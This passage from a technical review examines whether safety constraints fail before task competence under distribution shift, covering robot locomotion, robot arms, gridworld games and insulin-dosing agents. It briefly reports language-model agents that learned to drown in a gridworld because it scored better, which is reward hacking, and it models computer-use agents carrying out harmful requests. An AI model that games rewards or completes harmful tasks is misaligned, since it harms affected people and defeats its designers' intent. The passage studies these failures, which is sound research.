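The failure comes partly from training a policy to maximize reward under a cost limit. Where more cost brings more reward, the best policy goes right up to the limit, so any shift that raises the cost breaks the constraint. Task performance has no such threshold unless someone sets one. A policy can therefore break its safety constraint before it fails at the task, even if the shift damages both abilities equally.

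#### The bound and the penalty

SPiDR's remedy starts from a limit on how wrong the simulated cost can be. Suppose that after some action the simulator and reality disagree about where the robot will be next. As and colleagues measure the disagreement by the Wasserstein distance $D_W$, the least average distance by which probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other. They assume that the expected future cost changes by no more than $L_C$ for each unit of distance between two states. The error in future cost from one step is then at most $L_C D_W$. Adding up the discounted errors over all steps gives

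$$C_{P^*}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{P_\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(P_\xi,P^*)(s,a)\big],$$

where the last average runs over the states and actions that the policy meets in simulation. If the whole right-hand side stays within the budget, so does the real cost. The multiplier is large when the future matters: with $\gamma=0.99$, it is 99 times $L_C$.

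Nobody can compute $D_W$ without data from the real robot. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among several simulators with different settings. From the same state and action, $n$ simulators each predict a next state, and the method adds up the variance of the predictions over all the components of the state:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}),\qquad \tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

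If three simulators predict that a car's speed will be 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second, the variance is 0.01. If they predict 1, 2 and 3, the variance is 1, and the penalty is a hundred times as large. Training keeps the penalized cost $\tilde c$ within the original budget, which steers the policy away from manoeuvres whose outcomes depend heavily on the unknown friction or mass. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright, where small differences grow fastest.

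As and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way satisfies the real constraint as long as the penalty is at least as large as the error it stands for. Disagreement among the simulators is a reliable guide to that error only if they are close to reality, and the proof still includes a mismatch term that adding simulators does not remove. In the paper's own small example, all the simulators are identical and equally wrong, so disagreement among them cannot reveal the error. The only variance comes from chance, and it is slightly higher for the timid action (0.25) than for the bold one (0.24). A large enough $\lambda$ would still make the agent choose the timid action, but only because the penalty uses up the spare budget.

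#### Results on the two robots

On the race car, the reward was for approaching and reaching a goal, and the cost counted leaving the arena and hitting obstacles, with collisions weighted by the car's kinetic energy. On the Go1, the reward was for following commands to walk and turn, and the cost was 1 whenever any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. As and colleagues ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

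| | Real constraint | Real task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Car, plain domain randomization | Broken | Worse than SPiDR, because the car often overshot the goal |
| Car, SPiDR | Kept | Reached the goal |
| Go1, plain domain randomization | Broken | Dropped about as much from simulation as SPiDR's |
| Go1, SPiDR | Kept | Completed all trials without falling |

Whether the baseline kept its task performance depends on the robot. The car lost both task performance and safety. Excess speed could explain both, since a car that goes too fast misses its goal and hits things harder. On the Go1, domain randomization lost no more task reward than the safe method did, but only domain randomization broke the constraint, which fits the asymmetry claim. The constraint also failed when the experimenters repeated the Go1 test with a different training algorithm, so the result does not depend on one way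 of training.

However, the harm in the Go1 result is mild, because a joint in the outer quarter of its range has not yet reached its mechanical stop. As and colleagues chose this cost because joint sensors are accurate and because excessive joint motion can make the legs strike each other, which may cause a fall or damage the hardware. Breaking the constraint is therefore an early warning of an accident and shows that the robot has lost some safety margin. The reward and cost are also averages over trials, so we cannot tell from them how many individual runs completed the task unsafely.

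RAMU, another baseline in the same experiment, failed differently. It is a safe reinforcement learning method built to withstand errors in the dynamics, but it trains in a single simulated environment. On the real Go1, it followed commands in only 12 per cent of trials (with a standard error of 4.8 points) and fell in the rest. As and colleagues suspect that the main reason was the lack of domain randomization. With randomization, the Go1 seems to have learned to stay upright, but not with enough margin to keep its joints in range. A robot that has learned neither falls over, so its task competence and safety fail together.

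Results for the constraints were similar in six simulated tasks, where As and colleagues trained in one version of each simulator and tested in another. For a running quadruped, the test lowered the floor's friction and changed the torso's density, neither of which had varied in training. For the race car, only the test modelled the interaction between tyres and ground. Plain domain randomization violated the constraint in all six tasks, while SPiDR satisfied it in all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from a standard robotics benchmark, but it violated the constraint on the race car. SPiDR's reward was competitive with the best achievable in four of the six tasks, including the humanoid, the quadruped and the car.

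Simpler fixes did not keep the car within its constraint. In simulation, the car still violated the constraint in the test after the range of throttle settings used in training was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. On the real car, training with a smaller budget reduced the cost, but not by enough, even with a budget of zero. As and colleagues explain that a smaller budget makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, including in states that the simulator predicts well, while their penalty makes it cautious mainly where the simulators disagree. A budget of zero is also so strict that their training method found no policy that met it.

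SPiDR needs some tuning on the real robot to work well. Its designers first choose a range for $\lambda$ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost. They then test the largest value on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is safe only if that starting value is large enough, which depends on how well the designers already know their simulator's errors.

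## Does an agent that stalls or runs out of time stay safe?

An agent can fail by stalling until its time runs out, without falling over or crashing. Stalling can be harmless, but the agent can also do damage before it stalls or while it tries to get unstuck. In one count of 18,000 simulated runs by robot arms, the robots broke a safety limit in 58 per cent of failed runs and 22 per cent of completed runs.

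### Lava, timeouts and the price of stalling

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, separated stalling from accidents in a small computer game. Their agents moved on 5-by-5 grids, each with one goal cell and one lava cell. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for entering the lava, and either event ended the episode. If neither happened within 50 steps, the episode ended with a score of 0. The researchers counted a timeout as an acceptable failure and a step into the lava as a catastrophe. They trained agents on different numbers of grids, up to 1,000, then gave them one attempt at each of a set of new grids. The rules and dynamics stayed the same, so the only distribution shift was the unfamiliar layouts.

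The basic agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves each estimate towards

$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the best estimate available in the next state $s'$. In use, the agent takes whichever action has the highest estimate. Agents that performed perfectly on their training grids still failed on some new ones, and they often failed by walking into the lava instead of timing out. The DQN had this problem even after training on 1,000 grids.

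A timeout scores higher than stepping into the lava, so an agent that could detect that it was lost would have done better to wait. But the DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value, regardless of how reliable the estimate is. If, on a new layout, it values a safe step at 0.5 and wrongly values a step into the lava at 0.6, it steps into the lava. Choosing the highest estimate tends to select actions that the network has overrated, and a single overrated action next to the lava is enough for a catastrophe.

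Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was an ensemble, in which the agent averaged the estimates of nine networks trained separately from different starting values. If the nine errors were independent and of similar size, averaging would reduce the typical error to a third of a single network's. In one unseen grid, a network acting alone would have stepped into the lava, but averaging the nine estimates led to a different action.

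The other remedy was a blocker, a simple kind of shield. This separate network learned from the training records which actions had led straight into lava. During the test, it checked the agent's preferred action and, if it predicted a catastrophe with enough confidence, moved on to the agent's next-best action. If it rejected every action, the episode ended with the task undone but the agent unharmed.

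Both remedies reduced catastrophes significantly, even with few training grids. But with more than 100 training grids, a DQN with a blocker solved fewer new grids than a DQN without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker raised too many false alarms. A false alarm on the way to the goal makes the agent fail at the task, though still safely, when it would otherwise have succeeded.

In one version of the game the agent saw the whole grid, and in another it saw only the 3 by 3 cells around it and had to explore. Agents solved more of the new grids when they could see everything, but about the same share of episodes ended in lava. Every episode ends at the goal, in the lava or in a timeout, so the additional solved grids must have come mainly from episodes that would otherwise have timed out. Accidents therefore made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

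The remedies helped much less in CoinRun, a platform game. Kenton and colleagues removed every hazard except lava and trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, the largest with 200. Combining the five agents' choices worked about as well as using one agent, and slightly better when there were only 10 training levels. Kenton and colleagues suspect timing is the reason. In the grid, the fatal action comes one step before the lava, but in CoinRun the agent jumps several steps before it lands in the lava and cannot change course in mid-air. A blocker that recognizes danger only at the last step would also act too late.

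They then tested whether the agent could call for help in time. The signal was $U=\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the average of the five agents' estimates of future reward, $\sigma$ is the spread among them, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. With 10 training levels, including the spread improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. If the agent is already falling into lava, a warning one step ahead would help only if a human could stop the fall, since the agent can't.

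The scoring may also have mattered. In this version of CoinRun, the agent lost 5 points whether it hit the lava or ran out of time. The experimenters considered a timeout acceptable, but the reward favored it over death only because later penalties were discounted.

When an agent loses more points by stalling than by dying, training can teach it to die quickly. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language models on the test games from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one game, the agent has to cross an island to a goal without entering the water. It loses 1 point per step, and the episode ends when it reaches either the goal or the water. The smaller models learned to head for the water. They seemed to mistake it for a goal, and training reinforced the mistake because drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering. A model with 14 billion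 parameters learned to reach the real goal in one training run, but not reliably across runs.

| Game | Score for stalling | Score for a fatal accident |
|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 grid | 0 | −1 |
| CoinRun, simplified | −5 | −5 |
| Island | −1 for each step spent wandering | −1 for each step taken before the water |

A designer who wants a lost agent to stall must at least penalize stalling less than an accident. This is not enough, since agents in the grid experiment still walked into lava.

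The 2017 collection also includes a lava game built to test distribution shift. The agent trains on a map with a bridch across a lake of lava, then is tested on a map where the bridge has moved by one cell. It can pass by watching where the lava is and reacting, or by learning in training to keep as far from the lava as possible. The second method leaves a margin that protects the agent even if it never notices the change. The language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* scored very badly on this game before training. During training, their validation scores closely tracked their training scores as both rose. This was true even of the models that kept drowning on the island, so success in the lava game did not mean that a model handled danger well elsewhere.

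These games can show whether failures are safe, but they cannot confirm the asymmetry claim, because entering lava or water ends the episode and so an agent cannot succeed unsafely.

### Robot arms that fail and break things

A robot arm can fail to finish its task and also act unsafely in the same run. Many current arms use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded simulated runs by 24 such models and checked every run, completed or not, against up to eight safety constraints. The limits included 200 newtons of contact force (roughly the weight of 20 kilograms), 5 millimetres of movement by an object that was not part of the task, and 15 degrees of tilt for a held object. Other constraints covered slipping grasps, motor torque and contact between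 parts of the arm. A constraint applied only where it made sense for the task, so a robot could tilt a wine bottle to put it in a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the robot exceeded any applicable limit at any moment.

The tests used two existing sets of tasks, LIBERO and RoboCasa-365. LIBERO has four groups of tabletop tasks, and 18 models each did 200 runs per group. The 15 models with average success rates above 90 per cent still broke a constraint in 18 to 28 per cent of their runs. RoboCasa-365 has kitchen tasks, and nine models each did 900 runs across 18 of them. Depending on the model, 38 to 56 per cent of successful runs on these tasks were unsafe.

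OpenVLA-7B had the fewest unsafe successes on the tabletop, at 10.8 per cent of its runs, which might suggest that it was the safest model. Its overall rate of unsafe runs was 22.6 per cent, however, which is about average for the group. Many of its unsafe runs were failures, and the published rates make it possible to count those separately. Let $p$ and $q$ again be the shares of runs with the task done and with no constraint broken, and let $u$ be the share of unsafe successes. Then

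$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{success})=\frac{u}{p},\qquad \Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{1-q-u}{1-p}.$$

Applied to each group of tabletop tasks and added up, these formulas give the following counts for five of the models, each with 800 runs:

| Model | Unsafe among successful runs | Unsafe among failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | 86 of 555 (15%) | 95 of 245 (39%) |
| SmolVLA | 95 of 586 (16%) | 122 of 214 (57%) |
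| π0-FAST | 120 of 693 (17%) | 106 of 107 (99%) |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 192 of 754 (25%) | 32 of 46 (70%) |
| VLA-Adapter | 136 of 781 (17%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |

All five models were unsafe more often when they failed than when they succeeded, but the size of the gap varied greatly. π0-FAST broke a constraint in all but one of its 107 failures, so when it failed at the task, it almost always failed at safety too. OpenVLA-7B stayed safe in most of its failures. The two models differed most on the long tasks, where OpenVLA-7B broke a constraint in 23 of its 118 failed runs and π0-FAST in 74 of 75. The tasks and limits were the same, so whether a failed run was safe depended heavily on the model.

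On a different group of tasks, which involved putting groceries in a basket, OpenVLA-7B had no unsafe successes, but it broke a constraint in 29 of its 61 failures, most often because the robot touched itself with its arm. Counting only unsafe successes would have missed these violations.

About 56 per cent of failed runs were unsafe across all 18 tabletop models, and about 57 per cent across the nine kitchen models. Successful runs were unsafe much more often in the kitchen, at about 46 per cent compared with about 19 per cent on the tabletop.

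Failure and harm may be linked for several reasons. A violation can cause the failure, as when the robot knocks away the object it needs. Hard tasks may also produce more failures and more violations without either causing the other. Finally, a robot that never finishes usually keeps moving until the time limit, so it has more chances to hit something. These explanations would call for different remedies, but the totals are not enough to tell them apart.

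Fan and colleagues checked whether some models looked safe only because they did nothing. In 70 of the 81 combinations of model and task group, the robot touched something in every run. In the other 11, at most 7.2 per cent of runs had no contact. Excluding those runs changed a model's safety rate by at most 3.8 percentage points, so complete inactivity explains little of the apparent safety. However, a robot that picked up a cup and then froze would still count as active, and stalls of that kind may account for many of the safe failures.

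The violation rates also depend on the limits Fan and colleagues chose. With their force limit of 200 newtons, an average of 46 per cent of successful kitchen runs were unsafe. Raising the limit to 500 newtons reduces that share to about 26 per cent, and lowering it to 100 increases it to 71. Many of the force violations were brief, typically lasting one control step (a twentieth of a second) on the tabletop and four in the kitchen. Ignoring force violations that lasted only one step would remove 64 per cent of those on the tabletop, but 10 to 22 per cent of runs by the 15 most successful models would still be unsafe.

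In a trial on a real arm, failed runs were also unsafe more often than successful ones. SmolVLA tried to put groceries in a box 40 times, and one of the experimenters judged each run from video. Of the 26 successes, four (15 per cent) were unsafe because the object slipped or fell too early, though it still ended up in the box. Of the 14 failures, four to six (29 to 43 per cent) were unsafe. These numbers are small, and the videos could show only two of the eight kinds of violation.

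These results all compare different models rather than different degrees of distribution shift. A strong model in unfamiliar conditions differs from a weak model on familiar tasks, because the strong model may keep most of its skill and lose only part of what it learned. Even between models, skill was a poor guide to safety. The most successful model was also the safest in only two of the five groups of tasks.

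### New colours, new lighting and moved obstacles

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a household robot in simulation to find objects, pick them up or fetch them from another room. It used the usual CMDP method of an adjustable penalty on cost. The cost counted events such as damaging fragile items, touching a hot stove, and getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a narrow corner, so a robot that stalled in the wrong place could be unsafe by definition.

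When fetching objects, the robot succeeded in 63.7 per cent of runs, with an average harm score (called "cost") of 8.1. A robot trained with FLaRe, an earlier method aimed at task success, succeeded in 60.5 per cent, with a score of 43.4. Robots with similar success rates can therefore differ about fivefold in the harm they cause.

Zhang and colleagues also tested extreme failures, including situations where the robot might be unable to complete its task. The *SafeVLA* project page reports that their robot was more than 32 times safer than the comparison in such cases, which suggests that training can make failure less harmful. However, the ratio doesn't give the absolute level of harm, which may still be substantial if the comparison's was very large.

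Their paper also reports that the safe behaviour carried over to unfamiliar conditions. A later comparison by other researchers is less favourable. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) trained robots with SafeVLA's method and with their own, then changed the colours of the simulated scene, the lighting, or both, without changing the trained models further. The table gives the results for familiar conditions and for both changes together. Success here means that the robot completed the task without any violations, and cost is the average per run.

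| Task | Conditions | SafeVLA: success, cost | ShieldVLA: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | Familiar | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.9 |
| | Changed | 30%, 22.7 | 51%, 10.7 |
| Household robot, navigation | Familiar | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 |
| | Changed | 56%, 3.27 | 70%, 0.77 |
| Household robot, fetching | Familiar | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.50 |
| | Changed | 30%, 12.66 | 45%, 7.18 |

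SafeVLA's safety costs rose by 41 to 80 per cent, while its success rate fell by only 3 or 4 points. Success here requires safety, so the rate cannot show how often the robots reached their goals after breaking a constraint, even though the figures appear to fit the asymmetry claim.

For SafeVLA's wheeled robot, the extra harm came mainly from unsuccessful runs becoming worse rather than more frequent. Successful runs have no cost, so dividing the average cost by the share of unsuccessful runs gives the average cost of an unsuccessful run. This rose from $14.6/0.66\approx22$ to $22.7/0.70\approx32$. The share of unsuccessful runs rose only from 66% to 70%, which could be chance with 200 runs per condition.

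For the wheeled robot, the shift seems to have removed the whole benefit of SafeVLA's safety training. In familiar conditions, the same model fine-tuned without safety training had a success rate of 30 per cent and a cost of 22.2, almost exactly what SafeVLA had after the shift. The household robot kept much more of the benefit. Its navigation cost after the shift was 3.27, compared with 13.2 for the model without safety training in familiar conditions.

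ShieldVLA's costs rose on two of the tasks but fell on navigation. Its method estimates whether the robot can still avoid harm from its present situation. If $\ell(s)$ is a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, the estimate is of

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t),$$

the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A positive value means that some way of staying safe remains. During training, the robot learns from the task reward where the estimate is comfortably positive and learns only to restore safety elsewhere.

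Tayal and Nambi attribute the navigation result to unfamiliar images making the estimate more conservative, so that the robot starts recovering sooner. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the estimate is used only during training, and the finished robot runs without it. The robot may have learned a wider margin that happened to hold under the new conditions, or those conditions may have changed how it moved for some other reason. Its success rate did not fall, so it did not become safer by stalling more.

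A change of layout gives a clearer view, because *SafeDojo* (2026) reports task success both with and without the requirement to avoid collisions. The difference between the two is the share of unsafe successes. The experimenters trained robot arms with obstacles close to the target object and then tested them with obstacles further away but in the path of the arm. These are the results for a robot trained with SafeVLA's method:

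| Task group | Task done: old layout → new | Unsafe success: old layout → new |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 41.0% → 68.5% | 6.5% → 7.5% |
| Goal | 83.5% → 67.5% | 4.0% → 12.0% |
| Object | 54.5% → 67.0% | 19.5% → 4.5% |
| Long | 38.0% → 23.0% | 7.0% → 4.0% |

The results on the Goal tasks come closest to supporting the asymmetry claim. The robot still completed two thirds of these tasks, but its unsafe successes tripled. SafeDojo's own robot showed a similar pattern on them. Its task success fell from 80 to 64 per cent, and its unsafe successes rose from 1.5 to 8 per cent. On the Long tasks, however, unsafe successes fell along with task success. The Object tasks became easier and safer, probably because the obstacles no longer crowded the object the robot had to grasp. An unfamiliar layout can be easier, so the size of a shift alone does not predict whether task success or unsafe successes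 will rise or fall.

The same experiments included AEGIS, a shield that alters a robot's movements as it acts. In the familiar layout, the shield reduced unsafe successes from 13.1 to 3.9 per cent, but it also reduced overall task success from 52.1 to 32.4 per cent and safe successes from 39.0 to 28.5 per cent. Like Kenton and colleagues' blocker, it prevented some safe successes.

### Harm that takes skill

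Most of the harm so far has come from clumsy mistakes, such as stepping into lava or knocking over a bottle, and a more skilful agent should cause less of it. Other harms require skill, and an agent that lacks the skill cannot cause them even if nothing restrains it. For example, the tree-felling agents that Shah and colleagues trained could destroy the forest only after they had learned to chop quickly.

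The kitchen robots show both kinds at once. Fan and colleagues tested the two models below on the same tasks and starting positions. The four outcomes are calculated from the rates they reported.

| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 23.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 44.2% | 37.7% | 5.9% | 12.2% |

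The Xiaomi model completed almost twice as many tasks as the other model, but both broke a constraint in about half of their runs. The Xiaomi model had less than half as many runs that failed the task and broke a constraint, but nearly twice as many that completed the task and broke one.

Some kitchen tasks may be hard to complete without breaking a limit. When the robots moved an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model was unsafe. Fan and colleagues note that the task or the choice of limits could be at fault, since some jobs require firm contact. Either way, a robot that got better at this task would also have more unsafe successes.

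Lack of skill could matter more for computer-use agents, which are language models that operate software by clicking, typing and running commands. Serious misuse of a computer often takes many correct steps, and an agent that loses its way after the third may achieve nothing. Let $a$ be the share of harmful requests that an agent attempts instead of refusing, and $k$ the share of those attempts that it completes. The share of harmful requests it carries out is then

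$$h=a\,k.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an early model attempts 60 per cent of harmful requests and completes 20 per cent of its attempts, so that $h$ is 12 per cent. Its successor refuses more often and attempts only 30 per cent, but it completes 70 per cent of those, so $h$ is 21 per cent. Completed harm has risen by three quarters even though attempts have halved. To keep $h$ at 12 per cent, the successor would have to attempt no more than about 17 per cent of the requests. Lack of skill therefore gives less protection as models improve, and completed harm rises unless refusals increase fast enough to compensate.

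Conversely, distribution shift can hide a failed constraint. Suppose an agent normally attempts 10 per cent of harmful requests and completes 80 per cent of its attempts, so the rate of completed harm, $h$, is 8 per cent. In an unfamiliar operating system it attempts 40 per cent but gets lost so often that it completes only 10 per cent of those attempts, and $h$ falls to 4 per cent. The agent is now four times as likely to attempt a harmful request, but someone who counted only completed harm would conclude that safety had held while competence failed. The danger would return as soon as the agent learned to use the new system.

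Counting attempts and completions separately shows this, but it still doesn't measure the harm from attempts that stop halfway. An agent that is told to wipe a company's records and crashes after deleting half of them has caused harm without completing the task.

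## Do competence and safety fail together when both depend on one quantity?

In a regulation task, an agent has to keep a quantity such as temperature, voltage or a patient's blood sugar close to a target. A heating controller that lets a room overheat fails at this task and may also break a temperature limit. By contrast, a delivery robot can bruise someone and still deliver its parcel, because the collision and the delivery are separate events. In a 2026 test on simulated diabetes patients, seven of eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms met targets for both performance and risk on the patient they had trained on, then missed both on new patients. Performance and safety failed together here, but largely because both were measures of blood sugar.

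### Eight algorithms and nine new patients

People with diabetes produce too little of the hormone insulin or respond to it too weakly, so glucose builds up in their blood. Injecting insulin lowers glucose, and eating carbohydrate raises it. Very low glucose is the more urgent danger because it can quickly cause confusion or seizures, while high glucose usually causes harm more slowly.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals. Every five simulated minutes, the agent receives a glucose reading along with information such as how much insulin is still active and when the next meal is due. Kwon and colleagues judged the agents mainly on two measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The risk index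 is the average over time of

$$r(G)=10\,f(G)^2,\qquad f(G)=1.509\left[(\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\right],$$

where $G$ is the glucose level in mg/dL. The risk is almost zero at 112 and about 7.7 at both ends of the range. It reaches about 22 at either 50 or 250, so falling 20 below the range counts about as much as rising 70 above it. Time in range is the natural measure of task competence here, and a cap on the risk index can serve as the safety constraint.

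Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single patient, with separate policies for children, adolescents and adults, and for three conditions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. Training lasted 5 million steps, or almost 48 simulated years, in one-day episodes. They then tested each policy on nine other patients, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently in ways the agent could not observe directly. The test episodes lasted seven days, to give errors time to accumulate. According to the paper's appendix, the results for the training patient also cover seven days, so the longer episodes do not explain the difference between that patient's results and the others'.

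All eight algorithms are methods for solving a CMDP. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, for example, use an adjustable penalty on cost, while CPO limits each update to changes it estimates will keep the cost within budget. The table gives averages over all patient groups.

| Algorithm | Time in range: training patient → new patients | Risk index: training patient → new patients |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% → 76.7% | 4.09 → 5.72 |
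| CUP | 89.4% → 77.7% | 3.27 → 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% → 75.4% | 3.50 → 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.9% → 74.5% | 4.12 → 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% → 75.2% | 4.07 → 6.23 |
| RCPO | 83.0% → 74.1% | 4.70 → 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% → 74.4% | 4.80 → 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% → 38.8% | 20.34 → 19.97 |

The targets were a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5. Every algorithm except PCPO met both on the training patient and missed both on the new ones. PCPO failed badly on the training patient and about as badly on the new ones, so its training had failed before any shift occurred.

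These are averages over three training runs, and some of the margins are small. RCPO's risk index on the training patient was 4.70 with a standard deviation of 1.51, so at least one of its runs almost certainly missed the target there too. The overall decline is still unlikely to be due to chance, because all seven algorithms got worse on both measures by similar amounts.

### Why the two measures moved together

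Time in range and the risk index are calculated from the same glucose readings. Each reading within the range adds between 0 and about 7.7 to the sum used to calculate the risk index, and each reading outside it adds more. Moving readings out of the range therefore worsens both measures. An agent that keeps a patient in range less than about 35 per cent of the time cannot meet the risk target.

One measure can still fail without the other. If a patient's glucose is 112 for 70 per cent of the time and 190 for the rest, time in range misses its target but the risk index is only about 2.9, so only competence fails. If glucose is instead 112 for 85 per cent of the time and 40 for the rest, time in range meets its target but the risk index reaches about 5.5, so only safety fails. Such cases require many small departures from the range or a few extreme ones.

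They were rare in the experiment. The appendix gives results for each of the three conditions separately, which makes 21 results for the seven algorithms that trained successfully. In 14 of them the agent missed both targets, and in five it met both. The other two were FOCOPS and RCPO on type 1 diabetes, which met the target for time in range but had risk indices of 5.20 and 5.35. (The appendix figures are somewhat better on average than those in the main table, so the two sets should not be mixed.)

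Training tied competence and safety together as well. The cost at each step is a penalty $C_{\text{risk}}$ for glucose that is too low, too high or moving in a dangerous direction. The main part of the reward uses the same penalty:

$$R_\Delta=\sum_{k=1}^{24}\left[C_{\text{risk}}\big(\text{no action},k\big)-C_{\text{risk}}\big(\text{action},k\big)\right].$$

Here $k$ counts five-minute steps over the next two hours. A simple forecasting model predicts the patient's glucose with and without the proposed dose or meal, and the agent earns reward for how much its action is predicted to reduce risk. Smaller terms discourage unnecessary doses and meals. An agent that learns to earn this reward thereby learns to reduce the cost.

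The warehouse robot's reward and cost are based on different events, so a shift could in principle make it less cautious without making it steer worse. The diabetes agents' competence and safety were not separate in this way. Their failing together shows that a policy that satisfies its constraint on one patient may violate it on others, but it is weak evidence about whether constraints are generally more fragile than skills.

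### Did safety get worse by more?

For all seven algorithms, time out of range rose by a larger percentage than the risk index did. CPO's time out of range rose from 12.7 to 23.3 per cent, an increase of 83 per cent, while its risk index rose by 40 per cent. Comparing the risk index with time in range instead could be used to support the asymmetry claim, because risk rose by 36 to 80 per cent across the seven algorithms while time in range fell by only 10 to 14 per cent (12 per cent for CPO). But, as in the wet-floor example, this compares a measure of failure with a measure of success.

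The targets do not establish which measure fails first either. Kwon and colleagues compared the training patient with a group of new patients but did not test intermediate degrees of difference. If both measures changed linearly between the two, all seven algorithms would miss the risk target of 5 before the 80 per cent target for time in range. With a risk target of 5.5, all seven would miss the time-in-range target first.

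The rates of low and high glucose show which danger was more common on the new patients. Low glucose was more frequent than high glucose in all 21 results:

| Condition | Low glucose (below 70) | High glucose (above 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 7.8–13.4% | 0.3–5.4% |
| Type 2 with pump | 6.2–12.1% | 0.9–4.4% |
| Type 2 without pump | 10.2–20.8% | 0.1–1.6% |

Each range covers the seven algorithms. The paper describes these figures as event rates. They are evidently not simple shares of time, because they do not add up to 100 per cent with time in range.

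Low glucose was more common than high glucose, even though the training penalized it more heavily. Just outside the range, the penalty per mg/dL is 7.5 times as large for low glucose as for high glucose. The simulator also blocks insulin and forces a meal when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL. One likely reason low glucose was more common is that an agent can correct too small a dose with another dose but cannot remove insulin it has already given. If a new patient is more sensitive to insulin than the training patient, a dose that suited the training patient keeps lowering glucose after the agent detects the problem.

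After the shift, agents failed mostly by letting glucose fall too low, which is more dangerous than letting it rise too high. But the appendix has no matching rates for the training patients, so low glucose may have been the more common problem before the shift too.

### One shield that helped both measures and one that caused swings

Kwon and colleagues tried two shields on the new patients without retraining the policies. Their predictive shield pairs each of the insulin doses that the policy rates most highly with every meal size, then forecasts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each combination. It penalizes a combination if it predicts that glucose will fall below 80 or exceed an upper threshold set below 180. The penalty makes the policy much less likely to choose that combination but doesn't forbid it. The mildest setting in the main experiments divides the odds of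 choosing it by about 148.

The forecasts come from a neural network that learned several typical patterns of glucose change. For each patient, the shield finds the mixture of these patterns that best fits recent readings, so it can adapt to a new patient while the policy stays fixed. If glucose falls below 60, the shield pushes the policy towards carbohydrate and away from insulin without using the forecast. It switches the forecast off between 60 and 80, because small forecast errors in that range had caused repeated unnecessary corrections.

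The rule-based shield imitates the safety features of commercial insulin pumps and responds only to present conditions. Below 70, it forces the patient to eat and blocks insulin. Above 250, it forces a dose of insulin unless 2 units or more are still active. If glucose is below 100 and falling, it blocks further doses. These are the results for two of the algorithms on type 1 diabetes:

| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Risk index | Low glucose | High glucose |
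|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 4.82 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| | Rule-based | 82.7% | 6.00 | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| | Predictive | 86.9% | 3.23 | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 5.49 | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| | Rule-based | 73.2% | 9.35 | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| | Predictive | 85.8% | 3.90 | 4.0% | 2.4% |

In the paper's main results, the predictive shield improved both time in range and the risk index in 22 of 24 combinations of algorithm and condition, and the other two barely changed. Blocking a dose that would push glucose too low helps with both measures, because such a dose harms the patient and reduces time in range. The gains were largest for type 2 diabetes with a pump, where CPO's time in range rose from 82.3 to 95.2 per cent and its risk index fell from 4.68 to 1.99, according to the appendix. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues' blocker in the lava game and the AEGIS shield on robot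 arms both prevented some successes that would have been safe.

The predictive shield can only choose among the actions that the policy proposes, and it could not rescue PCPO. It also depends on accurate forecasts. Suppose the forecast overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the shield permits only actions with a predicted minimum of at least $70+\varepsilon$, then glucose after a permitted action stays at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The threshold of 80 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 10$. On unseen test data, the average forecast error ranged from about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to about 30 for children with type 1, so a margin of 10 could support only a weak guarantee for those children.

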